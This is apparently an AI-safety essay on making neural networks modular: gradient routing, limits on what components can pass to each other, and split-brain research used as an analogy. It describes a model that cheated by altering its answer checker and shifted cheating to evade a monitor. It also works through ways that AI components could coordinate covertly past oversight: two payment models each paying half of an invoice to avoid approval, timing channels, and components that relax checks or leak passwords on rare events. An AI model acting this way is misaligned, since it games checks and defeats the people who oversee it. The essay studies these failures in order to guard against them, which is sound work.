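The Bicameral Model joins two models that were already separate. A single network has no ready-made parts, so researchers have to create components during training or find them afterwards. Developers can train a network to put one kind of knowledge into a block of parameters that they later delete. Analysts can search a trained network for groups of units that seem to work independently.

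### Which data may change which parameters

For each training example, a network's gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Training then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Every example can normally change every parameter, so knowledge of a subject such as biology ends up spread through the network.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling these updates. The developer labels some data as the target and sets aside a block of units for it. A target example passes forward through the whole network as usual. On the way back, a mask blocks the gradients that would otherwise reach parameters through units outside the block. For one layer, this takes a single line:

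$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here *a* is the layer's output, and the mask *m* is 1 for units that may learn from the example and 0 for the rest. The "stop" function leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient, so the mask affects what the network learns without affecting its current answer. After training, the developer deletes the block.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. To check for leaks, they trained a separate decoder to redraw all ten digits from the 5–9 half alone. It redrew 5–9 well but produced almost the same picture for every image of 0–4. Without routing, an encoding learned from only half of the digits usually works well for the others too.

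Routing a few examples can also capture related knowledge. When Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single number in a language model's hidden state, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although nobody had routed them. They call this absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples build features in the block that also reduce errors on related unlabelled examples, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere.

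Absorption could make routing better than filtering out harmful data, because some of that data always goes unlabeled. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a small model's ability to predict children's stories that mention trees or forests. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the stories. But routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

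A larger experiment showed a dependence in the other direction. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to a block in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the block raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than the loss on virology, so the rest of the network had evidently come to rely on it. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the virology loss was still 0.18 above its original level, while the web-text loss was 0.03 above.

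### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to address both leaks into the kept parameters and reliance on the block. Their selective gradient masking treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Block during the forward pass | What the example can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | On | The block only |
| Unlabelled | On | The block and the kept parameters |
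| Labelled as other | Off | The kept parameters only |

The step in the last row trains the kept parameters to work without the block. The top row is stricter than in the original method, which masked only some layers. Even in those layers, target data could change the weights that carry a unit's output back to the hidden state, because these come after the mask. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all gradients normally, then set those for the kept parameters to zero.

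They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The block contained only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of up to 2,048 other units in each layer. They then left part of the Spanish text unlabeled and measured how much of it the kept parameters had learned.

Their measure of leakage is in training text, unlike the scores in bits for concept models. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out how much Spanish it takes to reach a given loss. In one run, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so the leakage was

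$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. But larger models also train on more text, so the total amount that leaks may not be smaller.

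### How quickly removed knowledge returns

A model might predict biology badly but still contain knowledge of it that a little training would make usable again. Retraining is a useful test for such leaks because the tester doesn't need to know how the knowledge is stored.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had seen everything. For comparison, they did the same with two filtered models and with one whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training, using an existing unlearning method:

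| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this test, the masked model had retained no more usable biology than a model that had never read the articles. But some of the removal may have been shallower than this result suggests. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with a filtered model that had less training but the same general knowledge. The masked model relearned faster at first, and then the two converged.

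The masked model also kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strictly filtered one, but on general topics it performed as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules attached to a shared core. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report results as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss, so a lower figure is better for a removed subject. With half the labels missing, the figure was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for filtering.

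In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal with both modules and filtering became more effective as model size increased. Resistance to retraining rose too, but Roland and colleagues always retrained on about half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. They ran the two largest sizes only once.

### Is absorption the reason?

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained model if nothing were masked. Spanish text mostly changed the block, and English text mostly changed the kept parameters. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the kept parameters, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish those parameters learned. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

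Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not find such a clear separation in exploratory tests on small tasks, although routing worked well. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by altering the program that checked its answer. A monitor caught only one of three kinds of cheating. Penalising the answers it flagged taught the model to cheat in another way, on about 26% of puzzles. When Ward and colleagues instead routed flagged answers to a removable block, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles with the block in place and almost none after it was removed.

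Absorption can't explain that result, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common. The model was already earning its reward by cheating in ways the monitor could detect, so other kinds would have added little. Routing still worked when Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on data that contained undetected cheating throughout, but they trained only one model per method. Routing has therefore worked in several settings, but probably not always for the same reason.

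### The block before its removal

These experiments measure what remains after the block is deleted. Before deletion, the block reads from the hidden state and adds to it like any other part of the network, so a leakage of 0.007 does not mean that only a thin channel connects the block to the rest of the network.

Strict separation also limits what the block can learn. With its block in place, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training. Shilov and colleagues then let biology articles update some shared parameters and made the block four times as large. The figure rose to 70%, but deleting the block still left the equivalent of 12%, compared with 1% under the strict version. The larger block may account for some of the difference, but learning biology also seems to require computation that the rest of the network can share.

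Developers of mixture-of-experts models face a similar choice about routers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that writes hazardous knowledge into removable experts but trains the routers on both hazardous and general data. Deleting the experts does not remove the hazardous data's influence on the routers.

Roland and colleagues' standard training never runs two removable modules at once, so no training loss depends on what a pair of modules does together. The modules therefore have no opportunity to develop a joint code, although they may still affect each other when a user switches both on. The version for missing labels lacks this protection because it runs every module on unlabelled data.

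### Clusters and weak links

If nobody divided a network during training, an analyst can treat it as a graph, with units as points and weights as links. A clustering program then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between. A common score for a group *C* is

$$\text{cut}(C) = \frac{\text{total strength of links leaving } C}{\text{total strength of all links attached to } C}$$

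Suppose the links attached to a group have a total strength of 1,000, and one link of strength 1 leaves it. The score is 0.001, which looks like almost perfect separation, but that link could carry the one bit that decides whether a payment gets a full check. The score measures only how strong the link is compared with the others, not what it does.

A link's strength may not even reflect its effect. Many networks use units that output max(0, *x*), and for these

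$$100 \cdot \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{x}{100}\right) = \max(0, x)$$

Dividing a unit's incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If the incoming weights cross the boundary between two groups, the connection between them now looks a hundred times weaker, although it carries just as much information. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme imbalance, but the example shows that small weights between groups can matter as much as large ones.

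Training a network to form separate clusters doesn't necessarily give the clusters separate jobs. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Golechha and colleagues that rewarded a network for forming clusters that did not interact. Each task then used a smaller part of the network, but the clusters did not become more specialised.

Disabling a component is a better test of its independence than measuring how often the router uses it. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) counted a family of experts as a clean module if disabling it harmed performance on its own subject at least three times as much as on any other. Only one of the six families, the one for Arabic, clearly passed. How often the router used a family for its subject did not predict the result.

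### Modules defined by what changes behaviour

Many different parameter settings of a network produce the same behaviour. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue informally that modular networks have more of these equivalent settings, and they base a measure for finding modules on this argument.

A small example shows the connection. Suppose one part of a network has an adjustable number *a* and another part has *b*, and changing either one away from zero has no effect by itself. If the parts are independent, changing both has no effect either. If they interact, changing both might alter the output by *kab*, where *k* is the strength of the interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues measure a change in behaviour by the average squared change in output over the training data, which here is

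$$L_B = k^2a^2b^2$$

They then ask how large a region of parameter settings keeps this number below a cutoff ε. If *k* is 0.01 and both *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1, the change never exceeds 0.0001, so the two parts count as fully independent under any cutoff above that.

Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately use a cutoff. In the theory they build on, ε becomes ever smaller, so that even the faintest interaction would count. But real training stops early, leaving some accidental noise alongside the useful algorithm, and they don't want to interpret that noise. They leave the choice of cutoff open but suggest, for example, the amount by which models trained from different random starts differ.

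Ignoring links whose average effect falls below a cutoff is reasonable for understanding a network's main algorithm, but risky when looking for hidden coordination. A link that changes the output by 1 on one input in 10,000 has an average effect of only 0.0001, so the cutoff could exclude it even if it completely determined what happened on that input. An analyst could lower the cutoff or measure the change only on the inputs that matter most, but would first have to know which inputs those were.

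### The remainder after two subspaces

Clustering units also fails if each unit takes part in several functions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look instead for subspaces, which are sets of directions in the hidden state. Their method learns a reversible transformation that converts the hidden state into three lists of numbers, one for each of two chosen functions and a residual for everything else.

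In an image model, regrouping whole units barely separated the content of pictures from their artistic style, but a trained transformation that could mix units separated the two clearly. Training the transformation on shuffled labels produced almost no separation, so it was not simply creating whatever division the researchers asked for.

To find out what the residual contained, Saha and colleagues used images of digits drawn in many styles. They trained one subspace to represent an image's content and another to represent which digit it was, without using any information about style. They then checked how often an image and its closest match in each subspace had the same style. The styles matched 19% of the time in the residual, 14% in the content subspace and 15% in the digit subspace.

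This is weaker evidence of a hidden remainder than it may sound. The content determines the digit, so the two can't be fully separated, and Saha and colleagues chose the pair as a case where their method should fail. It is also unsurprising that information nobody asked for ended up in the part reserved for everything else. Still, the result shows that an inspector who watches two well-chosen subspaces can miss much of what the network represents.

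Saha and colleagues also tested whether networks use the residual. They took ten small recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from one time step to the next, trained to judge either motion or colour. They then set each subspace to zero in turn:

| Part removed | Motion judgements correct | Colour judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
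| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Removing either of the two named subspaces mainly harms its own task, which makes them look like clean modules, but removing the residual lowers performance on both tasks by 15 percentage points. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual holds information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the subspaces. The experiment doesn't show whether the residual carries signals between the two tasks or supports each of them separately. One could test this by replacing the residual with its value from another trial that differed only in colour and checking whether the motion judgement changed.

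### Are internal channels scarce?

In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2023) proposed that neural networks normally pass information between distant parts only when training rewards it. That would make networks easier to inspect. The parts would be like a few hundred fur trappers scattered across Montana, who rarely hear from one another because getting a message through takes effort. Each part along a path in a new network would have to learn to pass the message on, so channels should form only where they lower the loss, and should carry as little as possible.

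The post presents this as an intuition, without a proof or an experiment, and points out a loophole. Two channels might depend on the same parameters, so that training for a useful one also creates an unintended one. Lucius Bushnaq, lead author on the degeneracy work, replied in the comments that whatever makes channels scarce should make such cases rare too.

Erik Jenner objected that a random network need not lose information. If every layer is as wide as the input and each unit's activation function is invertible, a network with random weights is almost certain to be invertible too. Its output then determines its input, and the mutual information between them is maximal. Jenner suggested that random networks make information hard to use instead of destroying it, and johnswentworth agreed that this was probably right.

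Transformers raise a further difficulty because all their layers write to one shared hidden state. The commenter MadHatter pointed out that attention in a newly initialized transformer is spread almost evenly over earlier tokens, so a change at one point slightly alters everything downstream. On this view, information spreads between parts of the network by default, and isolating them takes effort.

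Johnswentworth replied that many paths carrying the same signal amount to one channel. To count the separate channels, one can make small changes at many points and measure how many independent directions of change appear downstream. MadHatter tried this between the first and last hidden states at a few token positions. Many directions had almost no effect, but many others had effects nearly as strong as the strongest, so the result was inconclusive.

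Part of the disagreement is about whether a channel exists whenever information is available or only when something uses it. In the odd-and-even digit experiment, concept models sent the information without being trained to, and only receiving it took training. If that is typical, the shared hidden state makes a lot of information available, but later parts use little of it.

Saha and colleagues' other recurrent networks offer some support for scarcity. The networks used separate subspaces for two tasks with no computation in common, but not for tasks that shared computation. However, Saha and colleagues' test tolerates small side effects, which are what is in dispute.

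A more direct experiment would train a transformer on two unrelated tasks at once, so that passing information between them could not lower the loss. At intervals during training, it would replace the part of the hidden state used for one task with its value from a different input, then measure any change in the answer to the other task. The effect should be negligible from the start or soon fade if channels are scarce, but small effects should persist in many independent directions if the shared hidden state makes channels abundant. The experimenter could then make the second task depend on a single bit from the first. A channel that carried that bit and little else would support the scarcity hypothesis, while one that carried much more would be an example of johnswentworth's loophole.

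## How little communication coordination needs

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The operation can stop seizures from spreading, and it lets researchers study what two networks can do together after losing most of the connection between them. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf et al., 2025) compares three patients who had lost the whole corpus callosum with a fourth, BT, who had kept about 1 cm at its rear end. According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

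### Crossed and uncrossed trials

Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field, and mostly feels and controls the opposite hand. In all four patients, speech depended on the left hemisphere. When a patient names an object in the right hand, the left hemisphere can feel and name it, so the trial is uncrossed. When the object is in the left hand, the right hemisphere feels it but only the left can name it. That trial is crossed, because information has to get from one hemisphere to the other. A patient who does well on uncrossed trials and no better than chance on crossed ones understands the task but can't get the information across. Bekir and colleagues count this as a disconnection.

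The table gives the number of correct answers, with uncrossed trials first and crossed trials second:

| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | – |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides match (crossed only) | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Show where the experimenter touched a hand | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
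| Name an object by touch | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copy a pattern with coloured blocks | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | – |
| Make a hand gesture on command | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

BT showed no disconnection on any task, while the other three all showed clear signs of it. The researchers had expected BT to pass only the visual tests because, according to standard anatomy, the rear end of the corpus callosum serves vision and the part in front of it serves touch.

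TJ's results show how complete the separation can be. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing. But when they touched that hand, she could use its thumb to show exactly where.

Some of the comparisons are weak because there were so few trials. In the naming task, BT's score of four objects out of five counts as connected, while NR's score of three counts as disconnected. NR also did as well as BT with the blocks, perhaps because he had practised similar exercises. The touch result is much harder to dismiss, since TJ was right on only 4 of 30 crossed trials, no better than guessing, and BT was right on all 10.

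BT differed from the others in more than the surviving strip. The researchers first tested him almost six years after surgery, compared with 6 to 34 months for the others, and he was much younger at surgery than TJ and LJ. Some earlier patients who had kept only the rear end of the corpus callosum did show disconnections when researchers tested them within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain probably reorganised itself around the strip, but they have no tests from his first years after surgery to confirm this. Time alone is unlikely to explain his results, because many patients still have disconnections years after losing the whole corpus callosum.

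Brain scans support the behavioural results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients with some surviving fibres, even with only 1 cm left. After complete surgery, this coordination broke down widely. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that they had seen "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back, possibly leading to the surviving strip.

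### A thin strip with millions of fibres

A centimetre of the corpus callosum could still carry a lot of information. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, use a density of about 370,000 axons, or nerve fibres, per square millimetre. At the average cross-section of 689 square millimetres, a whole corpus callosum would have roughly 260 million axons. Bekir and colleagues did not measure the cross-section of BT's strip, but a strip 10 mm long and 5 mm thick would contain about 18 million. If each axon carried one independent bit per second, the strip could carry about 18 million bits per second.

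The tests need far less than that, since picking out one finger from five takes 2.3 bits. BT's results therefore show that a small fraction of a large connection can be enough, but they don't show that a few bits would be. By this estimate, the surgeon removed 93% of the connection. An engineer who deleted 93% of the links between two parts of a neural network would have just as little reason to assume the parts were independent.

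The whole bundle can be large even though the direct link between any two areas is small. Rosen and Halgren estimate that a typical pair of cortical areas on opposite sides of the brain shares only about 1,300 axons, and another fibre-tracing method gave about 130. They suggest that detailed information may often travel between distant areas through chains of dense local connections. Such chains could perhaps use whatever crossing fibres survive, which would fit the routing that Miller describes. Miller's team does not yet know whether there is a critical number of fibres below which the two halves stop coordinating.

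### What still crosses after complete surgery

Some information passes between the brain's hemispheres even when the corpus callosum has been cut. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret split-brain patients, reports that these patients can tell whether something has appeared anywhere in their visual field, and where. They can answer with either hand or in words. Most still can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field are the same.

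Simple signals take longer to cross between the brain's hemispheres after the corpus callosum is cut. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022) combined experiments in which people pressed a button as soon as they saw a flash. Healthy people were about 3 milliseconds slower when the flash appeared on the side opposite the responding hand, so that the signal had to cross, than when it appeared on the same side. The delay was about 9 milliseconds in patients who had kept the rear end of the corpus callosum, 44 in those who had lost all of it, and 61 in those who had also lost smaller connections between the hemispheres.

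de Haan and colleagues list three possible explanations for what survives, which could all be true at once. Connections deeper in the brain may carry information across. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side, in which case nothing needs to cross. Or one hemisphere may give the other cues through behaviour, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face.

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a case of such cueing from 1971. Experimenters flashed a number from 2 to 9 in the left visual field of a patient called LB, where only his right hemisphere could see it. LB could name the number aloud, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". The right hemisphere therefore needed to produce only one simple signal to pick out one of eight numbers, which is 3 bits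 of information. The signal's timing carried this information, as in a covert timing channel, and the silent count served as the clock. The experimenters could not tell whether the signal travelled through slight muscle movements or inside the brain.

Another patient played a guessing game between his hemispheres. Experimenters showed a digit to the right hemisphere, the patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower". Someone who always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most four guesses to find one digit in ten. De Haan and colleagues note that the patient may instead have known the digit all along and needed help only to say it.

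These methods are slow and suit tasks with few possible answers. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two images across the midline but could combine information from both sides when the task forced him to work step by step.

Researchers disagree about how much such abilities show. In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues argued from similar findings that these patients have divided perception but a single consciousness. Volz and colleagues replied that a small cue can convey where an object is much more easily than what it is. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, information about an object's location, but not its identity, crossed between the hemispheres.

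A split-brain patient's two hemispheres can seem to share information when they only share control of a hand. Patient JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. When he saw "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Each hemisphere had apparently used the hand to draw its own word, and the first drawing only looked like a combined idea because bows and arrows go together.

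### The rate that a pattern of behaviour requires

The silent count supplied the possible answers, so LB's right hemisphere did not have to describe the number it saw. Information theory can quantify how much communication this saves. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) ask how much components must communicate for their actions to fit together in a chosen way. This can be much less than they would need to tell each other everything they know.

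In the simplest case, chance determines *X*, the first component's action or situation. The first component sends a message to the second, which then chooses an action *Y*. The desired behaviour is a joint distribution, which specifies how often each pair of values should occur. The components can achieve these frequencies in the long run if and only if the message rate *R*, in bits per action, is at least the mutual information of the desired pattern:

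$$R \ge I(X;Y)$$

Suppose there are ten jobs. The first component gets one at random, and the second has to choose a different one, with each of the other nine equally likely. Describing the first component's job takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Avoiding it takes only log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits, because a random choice avoids it nine times out of ten.

The rate can be below one bit per round because a single message can cover many rounds. Both components start with the same long numbered list of random job sequences for the second component. The first component checks its next 100 jobs, finds a sequence on the list that never clashes with them, and sends that sequence's number. A random sequence avoids every clash with probability (9/10)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The list needs somewhat more than 38,000 sequences, so about 15 bits are enough to identify one, or 0.15 bit per round.

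Defaults can also replace part of a message. Suppose three components have to divide three jobs, and chance decides which job the first one gets. By default, the second component does job 2 and the third does job 3. If the first component gets one of those jobs, the component it displaces does job 1 instead. The first component then only has to tell each of the others whether to switch to job 1. This takes 0.92 bit per recipient, compared with 1.58 bits to name the job. Cuff and colleagues found a scheme that needs only 0.89 bit per recipient.

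Limiting each channel separately may not prevent coordination. For example, suppose one component sees a random bit and two others each produce a bit, so that the three bits form a parity code, always with an even number of 1s. Cuff and colleagues show that the first component's messages to the other two must total one bit per round, but that this bit can be divided between them in any proportion. A limit of half a bit per round on each channel would therefore still permit the pattern.

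### What common randomness changes

Common randomness is information, random or fixed, that components share in advance. If no component has its action set by chance, enough common randomness lets the components produce any joint pattern of actions without communicating. Cuff and colleagues give the example of a time stamp that every component uses to start the same random number generator, so their choices can match perfectly.

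The second component cannot learn from common randomness which job the first one received, because the shared numbers are independent of that job. Common randomness also doesn't lower the minimum communication rate if only the long-run frequencies matter. A scheme that works well on average over the shared random numbers must work at least that well for some particular set of them, so the components could always use that set. For this purpose, a list of sequences that training has built into both components would work as well as fresh random numbers.

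Common randomness does help if the actions also have to look random. Cuff and colleagues call this strong coordination. A statistician who saw the whole sequence of actions should not be able to reliably distinguish it from independent random draws from the desired pattern. For the ten jobs, the requirements per round are:

| What the components must achieve | Common randomness available | Message needed |
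|---|---|---|
| The right long-run frequencies | None | 0.15 bit |
| Actions that also look random | None | 1.85 bits |
| Actions that also look random | At least 3.17 bits | 0.15 bit |

Enough common randomness therefore makes the message about twelve times shorter without making the pattern more predictable. This matters when an inspector looks for regularities in the components' outputs. Components may also share fixed information from training, as when shared weights act as a key in subliminal learning.

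### A signal needed once in 10,000 tokens

Dangerous behaviour may depend on a situation that seldom arises. Suppose one component can recognise a situation that occurs at random in one token out of 10,000, and a second component should behave differently on exactly those tokens. The second component's action then reveals whether the situation has occurred, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the event:

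$$0.0001\,\log_2 10{,}000 \;+\; 0.9999\,\log_2 \frac{1}{0.9999} \;\approx\; 0.0015 \text{ bit per token}$$

Over a million tokens, this adds up to about 1,470 bits for roughly 100 events. Each event takes about 15 bits, mostly to identify the token where it occurs. A one-bit field that the sender could set at every token would have nearly 700 times the necessary capacity.

The required rate is lower still if the second component can afford mistakes:

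| Share of the rare events it reacts to | Share of other tokens it reacts to | Bits needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.0015 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.0007 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.0007 |
| 7.5% | 0% | 0.0001 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.0001 |

A limit of 0.0001 bit per token would rule out the first three behaviours but not the last two. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A system meant to catch every event would fail if it missed more than nine in ten, but a component that leaked passwords could do plenty of damage even if it succeeded only 7.5% of the time. A component that reacted to half of all ordinary tokens would be easy to notice if it produced strange output, but perhaps not if it only made a check slightly less careful.

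These rates are averages, and the theory lets the sender look at a long stretch of tokens before sending anything. A component that has to warn another immediately can't wait, but it could use a field that stays at its usual setting for thousands of tokens and changes only when the event occurs. The field could carry up to 1 bit per token but would convey only 0.0015 bit on average. An inspector who measured the information crossing it on 10,000 random tokens would have a 37% chance of seeing no event and therefore measuring zero.

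### Behaviour that needs no message

Components often see some of the same input. Let *S* be everything relevant that both of them already know. Applying Cuff and colleagues' result separately to each value of *S*, and averaging, gives the rate that the components still need:

$$R \ge I(X;Y \mid S)$$

Suppose the rare situation arises only in a certain kind of table. These tables account for one token in 1,000, and the situation affects one in ten of those tokens. If both components can detect the tables, the sender has to signal only which of the table tokens are affected, and the required rate falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0005 bit per token. If the second component can detect the situation itself, the required rate is zero.

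Two components can coordinate with no channel between them if they share an input and a rule. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment above $10,000. It uses two payment models, one for each of its bank accounts, and both see every invoice. If both follow the rule "pay half", then when an invoice for $18,000 arrives, each pays $9,000 from its own account. Together they pay the full amount without approval, because each payment is below the limit. Blocking all messages between the models would not change the result, since they don't send any.

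A shared rule can be enough for components to coordinate, even if they see different data. Two models that handle different suppliers could both use the date as a cue to relax their checks on the last day of each month, when human reviewers are busiest.

For the same reason, matching activity is poor evidence that two components communicate. In *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024) scanned six patients at rest, five of whom had lost the whole corpus callosum. Sensory networks were often active in both hemispheres together, while networks for more complex functions were often active in only one. The researchers suggest that signals still cross through deeper parts of the brain. But the two hemispheres also share a body and its surroundings, which could make their sensory activity rise and fall together without any communication. Researchers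 can tell these explanations apart by giving an input to only one side and looking for an effect on the other. In the invoice example, an inspector could show the two payment models different amounts. If each kept paying half of the amount it saw, the inspector would know that they were following a common rule rather than each other.

### Why no number of bits is safe for every system

The theory guarantees that components cannot keep up a particular pattern of behaviour in the long run if they can exchange less than *I*(*X*;*Y* | *S*) bits per action. To use this guarantee, someone has to specify the behaviour they fear and work out what the components already share. A limit that rules out one behaviour may still permit another that is just as harmful. The limit also depends on which components are involved, so one that is strict enough for two unrelated models may be useless for two copies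 of the same model.

Judging a channel over the long run may also be the wrong standard, because one short message is enough to cause some harms. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion covers this kind of leak.

In the original invoice system, the payment model has only the date order to indicate which suppliers are new. If it could look up each supplier's payment history before choosing a check, it could identify new suppliers by itself. The company could then require a single date format, which would reduce the channel's capacity to zero, and the model could still pay new suppliers with almost no checks.

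## Limiting what components can pass to each other

A company can close the date-order channel by requiring one date format, because an invoice record has only a few features that can vary. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has far too many features to standardise one by one. Designers can instead limit how much information the whole interface carries, however the components encode it. This limit also covers legitimate content, so if an interface can carry 30 bits and the receiver's task needs 5, the other 25 are available for leakage.

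### Discrete messages

The simplest limit is a message of fixed length. If one component can send another only *m* symbols from an alphabet of size *q*, there are *q^m* possible messages, so each use carries at most

$$m \log_2 q \text{ bits}$$

If one component can send another only ten symbols from an alphabet of 16, it can pass at most 40 bits. This limit holds for any input and any training, even if nobody understands the code the components use. It assumes only that nothing else passes between them and that the designer has counted every possible message. For example, a one-bit field that the sender may leave blank has three possible values, so it can carry up to about 1.58 bits.

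Rounding continuous numbers into symbols removes small differences, such as the one between concept scores of 0.61 and 0.63, but it doesn't make a wide interface thin. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each rounded to 0 or 1, can still carry 4,096 bits.

A stricter alternative is a trained codebook, a list of vectors that the designer freezes after training. The interface finds the vector on the list most similar to the sender's output and passes on only that vector's position. With 1,024 entries, a message carries at most 10 bits, even if each entry is a vector of 4,096 numbers. This limits how much information a message carries but not what it is about, so training could still give an entry a meaning that nobody intended.

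How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the permitted message contains enough information for the task. Almudévar and colleagues tested two concept models that pass only 0s and 1s to the classifier. On photographs of animals, these models were right 90–92% of the time, compared with 91% for an ordinary soft model. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects where the concepts give little information about the answer, they were right 24% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the soft model.

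### Gaussian noise

If the receiver needs continuous numbers, the designer can add random noise to each one. Suppose the sender's number *x* has an average square, or power, of at most *S*, and the interface adds independent Gaussian noise of power *N*. The information that *z*, the received number, carries about *x* is the uncertainty about *z* minus the uncertainty that remains once *x* is known. The remaining uncertainty is just that of the noise, ½ log₂(2π*eN*). The power of *z* is at most *S* + *N*, and a Gaussian variable has the highest entropy of any with the same power. Therefore

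$$I(x;z) \le \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(S+N)\big) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

For *d* numbers with separate noise, the sender does best by spreading its power evenly, which gives a total of at most

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right) \text{ bits}$$

If a channel passes 4,096 numbers and the signal power is 1% of the noise power, each number carries only about 0.007 bit, but together they carry up to 29 bits per use. To keep the total below 1 bit, the signal power would have to be less than about 0.034% of the noise power.

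A receiver can recover a signal this faint by adding up all 4,096 numbers. Suppose the sender makes them all slightly positive to send a 1 and slightly negative to send a 0. With the signal at 1% of the noise, the receiver is wrong less than once in ten billion uses. Even at the ratio of 0.00034, it is right 88% of the time, which could be enough to get many payments past a check.

The formula's limit holds only if the designer caps the signal power. Otherwise, training can make the sender multiply its numbers by 100 and the receiver divide them by 100. That raises the signal power 10,000 times, and an interface meant to carry 29 bits can then carry more than 13,000. The interface should therefore scale down any vector that exceeds the power limit before adding the noise. The limit should apply to each use, not just to the average, because a sender could otherwise stay silent for thousands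 of tokens and then send one very strong signal.

The receiver must also be unable to predict the noise, as Millen's machine with a single switch showed. Software usually generates noise from a starting number called a seed, and a component with access to the seed could subtract the noise exactly. The noise must remain on after training.

### A trained penalty on information

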